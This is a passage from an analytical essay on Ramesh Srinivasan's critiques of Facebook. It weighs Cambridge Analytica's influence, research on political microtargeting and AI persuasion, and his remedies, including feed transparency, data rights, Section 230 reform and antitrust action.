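Wylie told the senators that the firm looked for emotional weaknesses, such as neuroticism and paranoia, and designed messages to exploit them. He answered sceptics by pointing to published research on profiling. The ICO, however, found that the firm relied mostly on free, widely used software for building predictive models, and that its own staff worried that their bosses were overstating what it could do. Investigators suspected that Kogan's data had played some part in the 2016 presidential race, but they could not establish which of the data, if any, was used in a particular campaign.

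Some of the uncertainty comes from missing evidence. Several senior figures refused to be interviewed, and some of the seized devices were damaged or encrypted. Byline Times (2020) objected that the press had treated a letter of limited scope as if it cleared the firm, especially over the Brexit referendum. The ICO had found that Kogan's data could not have been used in the referendum, because the data he gave the firm was about American voters. On the American election, its answer was closer to "unknown". Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, had written in 2018 that "we may never know" whether targeting had swayed people without their knowledge. SCL, a technology-law society unconnected with the firm, quotes the passage in *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018).

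Cambridge Analytica was also only one of the campaign's suppliers. The New York Review of Books reported that Trump's team used three voter databases, including one from the Republican National Committee. Ben Scott, a technology policy specialist, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in September 2018 that the firm had no "special sauce" and had basically used the microtargeting tools that Facebook offered to everybody (openparliament.ca, 2018). He still thought those tools worked, and he wanted governments to regulate them instead of concentrating on one notorious customer.

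The campaign's Facebook advertising fits Scott's view. Grassegger reported that on the day of the third presidential debate, the campaign tested 175,000 variations of its advertisements, most of which differed only in details such as a heading, a colour or a caption. An advertiser can see which version people respond to and spend more on it without knowing anything about anyone's personality.

Andrew Bosworth, a senior Facebook executive who had supported Clinton, came to a similar conclusion in an internal memo that became public in early 2020. He thought Facebook was responsible for Trump's election but played down Cambridge Analytica's part in it, according to Democracy Now!'s *Democracy For Sale*. Trump won, he wrote, because he ran "the single best digital campaign I've ever seen from any advertiser". Bosworth knew the advertising system well, but his company sold the advertisements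 and had an interest in believing that they worked. Even if the campaign was well run, its advertising was not necessarily the reason Trump won.

### Experiments on tailored messages

Grassegger's article included early results from experiments on personality targeting by Sandra Matz and Michal Kosinski, the psychologist whose research on Facebook likes had preceded Kogan's work for SCL. Facebook advertisements that matched people's personalities drew up to 63 percent more clicks. But the advertisements were for products, and clicking on one is a much smaller step than changing a political opinion.

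In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg, Hewitt and colleagues first tested advertisements about American policy issues to learn which worked best on which kinds of people. They then compared targeted messages with simpler strategies, such as showing everyone the advertisement that had done best overall. When all the messages concerned the same issue, targeting was on average at least 70 percent more persuasive than the alternatives. The effects themselves were small, however, and the advantage appeared mainly for one of the two issues studied. Using more than one personal characteristic to choose the message brought no detectable further benefit. A campaign might therefore gain from targeting by party or age alone, without data like Cambridge Analytica's.

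Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky came closer to what Srinivasan described. In *The Persuasive Effects of Political Microtargeting in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they found that people rated political advertisements as slightly more persuasive when the wording suited their personality, though people can rate an advertisement as persuasive without being persuaded by it. The researchers also showed that a language model could write these tailored advertisements automatically, which removes much of the cost of producing them.

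The largest test used conversations with chatbots instead of advertisements. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Using personal data to tailor the arguments to each individual added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion, much less than Nix's sales pitch would suggest. Training a model specifically to persuade mattered far more, raising its effect by as much as 51 percent.

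These experiments measured opinions, while the campaign in Miami was trying to affect turnout. Researchers disagree about whether online advertising can affect turnout. Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the Miami Herald that his studies had found negligible effects on voters. Young Mie Kim of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had preliminary results in which people who saw "voter suppression" advertisements in 2016 were 3 percent less likely to vote than people who did not see them. The advertisements she studied came from groups that nobody could trace, and some gave false instructions about how to vote, so the result does not directly apply to the Trump campaign. The people who saw them may also have differed from other voters to begin with.

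The same difficulty affects the turnout figures from Florida. Turnout among Black voters in the deterrence group fell by 8.2 points from 2012, compared with 6.9 points for Black voters overall. But the campaign had picked people it thought were wavering, and they might have stayed at home more often even without the advertisements. Barack Obama's absence from the ballot would also have lowered Black turnout. Patricia Johnson, a Democrat in the Miami suburb of Opa-locka, was in the deterrence group, remembered no negative advertisements on Facebook and voted for Clinton.

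Trump won Florida by more than 112,000 votes. In the heavily Black areas along Miami's Interstate 95, nearly 60,000 people in the deterrence group did not vote. Even if all of them had voted for Clinton, she would still have lost the state. The campaign also labeled voters "deterrence" elsewhere in Florida and in other battleground states, some of which were much closer, but nobody has shown how many people there stayed home because of what they saw on Facebook.

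## His remedies, from explaining the feed to a digital bill of rights

In a March 2017 op-ed, Srinivasan blamed both the feed and targeted advertising, but the changes he sought from Facebook concerned only the feed. He wanted the public to press the company to explain its ranking algorithm and give users more control over it. He proposed no law, and he did not ask Facebook to publish dark posts or limit what campaigns could learn about voters. By 2020 he no longer expected the company to reform itself, and his digital bill of rights also covered the personal data used to target advertising.

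### Explaining the feed and letting users adjust it

Srinivasan wanted Facebook to tell users why it had chosen a post, but not to publish its code. The reason might be their location, the number of friends they had in common with the post's author, or its similarity to other posts. A user who saw her cousin's angry post about immigration might learn that it ranked high because she often liked his posts.

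In 2019 Facebook introduced a similar feature called "Why am I seeing this post?". The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, requires them to state in plain language the main criteria they use to recommend content and why some count for more than others. But Srinivasan had complained mostly about the posts that users never saw, and a note explaining why a user sees the cousin's post gives her no information about the newspaper article that ranked too low to reach her.

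He also proposed filters that would let users choose which parts of the world and what range of political opinion they saw. The evidence on whether people would choose opposing views is mixed. Some participants in Levy's experiment subscribed to outlets from the other side when he offered them, and a filter could have stopped Facebook from holding back those outlets' posts. But González-Bailón and colleagues found that the news people engaged with was even more divided by party than the news they saw. Many users might therefore use a filter to narrow their feeds, and those who asked for opposing views would probably be people already curious about them.

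The Digital Services Act gives Europeans a cruder choice by requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that does not rely on profiling the user, such as a chronological one. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed after they had switched it off, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice. Even a lasting choice may do little to reduce polarization, since three months of a chronological feed had no measurable effect on Americans' attitudes in 2020.

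Srinivasan's third idea was to revive open-ended browsing. Facebook could show posts by strangers, let people browse the networks of others who gave permission, and gather posts on one topic from several political perspectives and cultures. Permission would have been hard to arrange because one person's network consists of other people's posts. Kogan's app had already exposed this problem.

Facebook has since filled its feed with posts by strangers, though its software still chooses which posts users see. In a 2025 antitrust ruling, Judge James Boasberg noted that Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook looking at posts from friends. Users now see far more from outside their own circle, as Srinivasan wanted, but they aren't doing the browsing that was supposed to broaden their view.

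Srinivasan also wanted the browsing tools to show how credible each news source was. In 2017 he left the companies to develop these indicators, and he called Facebook's plan to promote vetted stories in its trending list "a step forward". He did not say who should judge credibility, the question behind his main objection to fact-checking three years later.

For the longer term, he wanted schools and other institutions to teach political literacy, the ability to compare sources, notice how a story is framed and ask whose interests it serves. He advised readers to treat no source as infallible. That is sensible, but the lessons would need to show why some sources deserve more trust than others. The same op-ed quotes Trump boasting that the public no longer believed the news media, and teaching people to doubt everything equally would have suited Trump.

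### From public pressure to legislation

In an October 2019 article promoting *Beyond the Valley*, Srinivasan asked whether people were supposed to "blindly trust tech titans" whose first loyalty was to profit. He wrote that Facebook had promised in 2018 to follow European privacy rules everywhere, but that in the same year it had worked with legislators and lobbyists to gut a law against scanning people's faces without their consent. He now described mass surveillance as a feature of Facebook's business, so public pressure alone was unlikely to end it.

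His fullest short statement of the digital bill of rights is in the June 2020 CNN op-ed with Rene Bermudez, which UCLA quotes at length. It has four parts:

- Companies would disclose what data they collect about people, who collects it and why.
- The public would audit and govern algorithms, including facial recognition.
- People would receive money for the data that companies take from them.
- The government would actively investigate the largest technology companies under antitrust law.

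That autumn, in PBS SoCal's *Beyond Silicon Valley*, he also proposed a crackdown on data brokers and tighter limits on how companies store and use personal data. He called transparency, his main demand in 2017, the minimum people should ask for.

By this time elections were only part of his case. In April 2020 he told the Ralph Nader Radio Hour that public alarm over Russia and Cambridge Analytica could serve as "little Trojan Horses". He said these scandals mattered symbolically but did not address the deeper injustice built into the internet, and he wanted to use them to draw people's attention to it. This helps explain why some of his proposals have little to do with how people vote. On Democracy Now! that October, he went from discussing audits of platforms to discussing a universal jobs guarantee.

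#### Ro Khanna's Internet Bill of Rights

Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for part of Silicon Valley, had proposed similar rights before Srinivasan, drafting ten principles at the request of Nancy Pelosi, his party's leader in the House. Under the principles in *Facebook's and Google's Breaches Show It's Time for an Internet Bill of Rights* (Khanna, 2018), people could see the data companies hold on them, correct mistakes, and move their data to a rival service. Companies would need people's consent to collect or share their data, and would have to secure it and report breaches promptly. Other principles cover net neutrality, affordable internet access and discrimination based on personal data.

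Srinivasan interviewed Khanna for *Beyond the Valley*, and both wanted people to know what companies collect. But Khanna's list does not include auditing the software that ranks posts or making companies pay for data. Khanna's principles would have done more about Cambridge Analytica's misuse of data than about the feed, because requiring each person's consent would have protected the friends of Kogan's app users. Srinivasan's programme covers both problems but is much vaguer. Khanna's rights could go into a statute with some drafting, whereas Srinivasan's "public governance" leaves open who would govern and what they could order a company to do.

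#### Limits on data brokers and political advertising

Some governments have since acted on data and advertising. California's Delete Act lets residents send one deletion request to all registered data brokers, which had to begin processing these requests in August 2026. The act does not cover the voter files that campaigns get from public records.

The European Union went further with rules on political advertising that took effect in October 2025. Each advertisement must carry a label showing who paid for it and whether it was targeted. Online, sponsors may target people only with personal data that those people provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for political advertising. The rules ban profiling by ethnicity, religion or political opinion. They would have outlawed much of what the Trump campaign did in Miami.

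Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, as Google did. That stops paid microtargeting on Facebook there, but it also deprives new parties and small campaigns of a cheap way to reach voters. Ordinary posts still circulate, so parties now depend more on the ranking algorithm.

The United States has no comparable federal rule. At the October 2020 Senate hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar asked Zuckerberg whether Facebook fully disclosed which groups political ads targeted, as her proposed Honest Ads Act would have required. He said Facebook showed the audiences "in broad terms" and that more detail could raise privacy problems.

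### What a payment for data would be worth

The proposal to pay people for their data is the easiest to test with numbers. Facebook (2020) reported a 2019 profit of $18.5 billion on revenue of $70.7 billion, a margin of 26 percent. Dazeinfo (2020), citing the company's filings, gives revenue per user worldwide and for the United States and Canada. Multiplying those figures by 26 percent gives a rough profit per user.

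| Facebook in 2019 | Revenue per user | Approximate profit per user |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | $29.25 | $7.65 |
| United States and Canada | $139.35 | $36 |

If Facebook had given away its entire profit, an American user would have received about $3 a month. This estimate may be too low, because it assumes that the company was no more profitable in North America than elsewhere. It also reflects the $5 billion that Facebook set aside that year for its privacy fine, without which the payment would have been nearly $4 a month. However, the revenue includes Instagram, while the user count covers only Facebook. Revenue comes to about $24 for each of the 2.89 billion people who used any of the company's apps.

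Paying users a few dollars a month would not reduce inequality much, and it would do even less for elections, because users who accepted the money would still see the same feed and targeted advertisements. Tisne (2018), in *It's time for a bill of data rights*, objects to the underlying idea that people own their data. Even if someone refuses to share their data, a company can draw conclusions about them from other people's data, as SCL did with its personality scores. Tisne would give people rights over how organisations use data, whoever it came from.

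Srinivasan himself had doubts about payments. When Nader raised the idea, he replied that people needed more than "handouts" within a broken system, and that workers and the public should own part of the companies. But ownership would not bring much control over Facebook, because Zuckerberg holds shares with extra votes. Nathalie Maréchal of Ranking Digital Rights, a group that assesses technology companies, made this point to Srinivasan at a 2021 event recorded in *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy* (Hendrix, 2021). She considered Zuckerberg's control an obstacle to every other reform, and Srinivasan agreed.

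### Fact-checking under company control

After the 2016 election, Facebook began paying outside organisations to check posts. They rated posts for accuracy, and Facebook labelled those rated false and showed them to fewer people. Srinivasan and Bermudez objected that the company chose whom to consider credible. Facebook said that Poynter's International Fact-Checking Network certified its checkers, but Srinivasan and Bermudez replied that "its engineers and corporate execs get the final say".

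This was unfair to the checkers, who reached their own verdicts, but accurate about the consequences, because Facebook decided how far to demote a false post and exempted politicians from the checks. The company also decided whether to have a programme at all, and in January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end third-party fact-checking in the United States, saying that the checkers had been too politically biased. Its replacement, Community Notes, lets users propose corrections and publishes those found helpful by people who usually disagree.

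Zuckerberg's decision supports Srinivasan's warning about relying on a private company for this work, although he would hardly have welcomed the result. Under Community Notes, executives and experts no longer judge what is true, but Meta still writes the rules and can cancel this program too. Srinivasan and Bermudez did not say who should settle disputes over the truth. An official body would be more dangerous than a company if the government of the day, which in June 2020 was Trump's, appointed its members.

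### Section 230 and Republican complaints

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, shields internet companies from liability for their users' posts and lets them remove posts they consider objectionable, even if the posts are legal. Trump's May 2020 order tried to make the liability shield depend on how a company used this power to remove posts. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), platforms would have to moderate in "good faith", a standard that the Federal Communications Commission would be asked to clarify. A company that labelled the president's posts could then face many lawsuits over what other users posted.

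Srinivasan agreed with the order's critics that it was not an honest attempt to protect free speech. He told Democracy Now! that labelling a misleading tweet did not violate Trump's freedom of speech. His prediction that the order would fail was never tested in court, because President Biden revoked the order in May 2021. Srinivasan still thought Trump had raised a real issue. He said the platforms "are indeed publishers", and he wanted to revisit Section 230 in the public interest.

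He did not explain what change he wanted, and weakening the law might not have helped. Most political misinformation is legal. Someone who falsely claims that postal voting is full of fraud has usually broken no law and defamed no one, so a platform without immunity would still face little legal risk for hosting the claim. It would face more risk from posts accusing a named person of a crime, and might remove true accusations along with false ones to avoid being sued. The ACLU (2020) defended Section 230 for this reason, saying it lets platforms carry all sorts of speech. By 2021 Srinivasan had worked on several bills to reduce the immunity, but he said they missed the larger problem of private control.

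Abril (2020) reported in *4 key moments from the Senate's showdown with Big Tech CEOs* that in October 2020 senators from both parties wanted to change the law, but for opposite reasons. Democrats complained that the companies left harmful material up, while Republicans complained that they suppressed conservatives. Srinivasan rejected the Republican charge on Democracy Now!, saying that "the opposite is exactly what is true". PBS SoCal described him around that time as an adviser to Biden's campaign.

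His evidence was that disinformation, foreign interference and Cambridge Analytica had all favoured the right. That shows who used the platforms, but is little evidence of how the companies treated them. If conservatives posted more false stories, a company applying the same rule to everyone would remove more conservative posts. The presenter had just given him a better example, a report that Facebook had adjusted its code to help right-wing publishers and hurt left-leaning ones. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also told the senators that his company had rejected advertisements from Biden's campaign. A few cases cannot establish an overall bias in either direction. Outside auditors with access to the companies' records might be able to, which is a good argument for the audits Srinivasan wanted.

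### Public governance and the First Amendment

The Digital Services Act provides mainly for auditing how ranking algorithms behave, rather than for public governance, which would let someone other than the company change them. The largest platforms must assess the risks they pose to elections, pay independent firms to audit them every year, and give approved researchers access to data, but they still design their own feeds. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, poor advertising records and obstacles to researchers, not how X ranked posts.

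In the United States, public governance would also have to comply with the First Amendment. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their views. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But in its guidance on feeds such as Facebook's, the majority said that a platform makes expressive choices, much as a newspaper editor does, when it decides which posts to include and how to order them under its own content standards. The government may not override those choices merely to produce a better balance of ideas.

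This is a serious obstacle to the strongest version of Srinivasan's proposal. If a public body ordered Facebook to show conservatives more liberal posts, it would be doing what the Court said a state could not do. Srinivasan himself describes the platforms as publishers, which adds to the difficulty because publishers have a well-established right to choose what they print.

The ruling leaves some room for regulation. The majority said it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to how users behave, without regard to any content standards. EPIC, a privacy organisation, reads the protection as covering only the enforcement of a platform's own guidelines. On that reading, Congress might be able to regulate the part of the software that promotes whatever gets the most comments. But Facebook's feed combines this kind of ranking with content rules, so a court would have to decide whether the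 two can be separated.

Of Srinivasan's remedies, Congress could most easily turn into law his modest 2017 request that Facebook explain why a post appears in a feed. Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* notes that the Court accepted a more lenient test for the two states' disclosure rules, which made platforms explain why they had removed a post. Under that test, a government may require factual, uncontroversial information if providing it is not too burdensome. A duty to explain the feed would be similar, though Facebook would have to do it for billions of posts.

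By October 2021 he wanted public-interest organisations to take charge of auditing, design and moderation. He was responding to a proposal by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama for "middleware", independent services that users could choose to filter their feeds. Srinivasan had suggested similar filters in 2017, but he now thought middleware left too much to the market and would not change the algorithm that made hateful posts popular. He conceded that there is "no single public" and suggested hiring journalists in countries such as Myanmar to guide moderation there. That would help with the ignorance of local politics he had criticised, but it leaves open who should decide when Americans disagree about their own feeds.

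He had seen people govern technology together on a smaller scale. Indigenous communities in Oaxaca, Mexico, own their mobile phone networks and make decisions about them in assemblies. But unlike a platform with 2.5 billion users, these networks connect calls without ranking what people say, and their members live near one another.

### Antitrust

The government did take up the last part of the digital bill of rights. In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook, alleging that it had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly in social networking, and later sought to make the company sell both. Judge Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. He found that TikTok and YouTube now competed with the company for users' time, and that the FTC had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

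Srinivasan told PBS SoCal that antitrust action could increase competition and innovation without putting the companies out of business. But more competition would not necessarily make the feed less divisive. If Instagram were split from Facebook, both would still sell advertising and need to keep people watching. A rival could attract users with a less divisive feed, but only if enough of them preferred it to one that was better at holding their attention. Srinivasan and his co-author Dipayan Ghosh suggested in 2021 that regulators might instead treat the platforms as public utilities, with obligations to the people who depend on them. That would not require proving a monopoly in court, but any obligation that dictated the content of the feed would face the same First Amendment problem.
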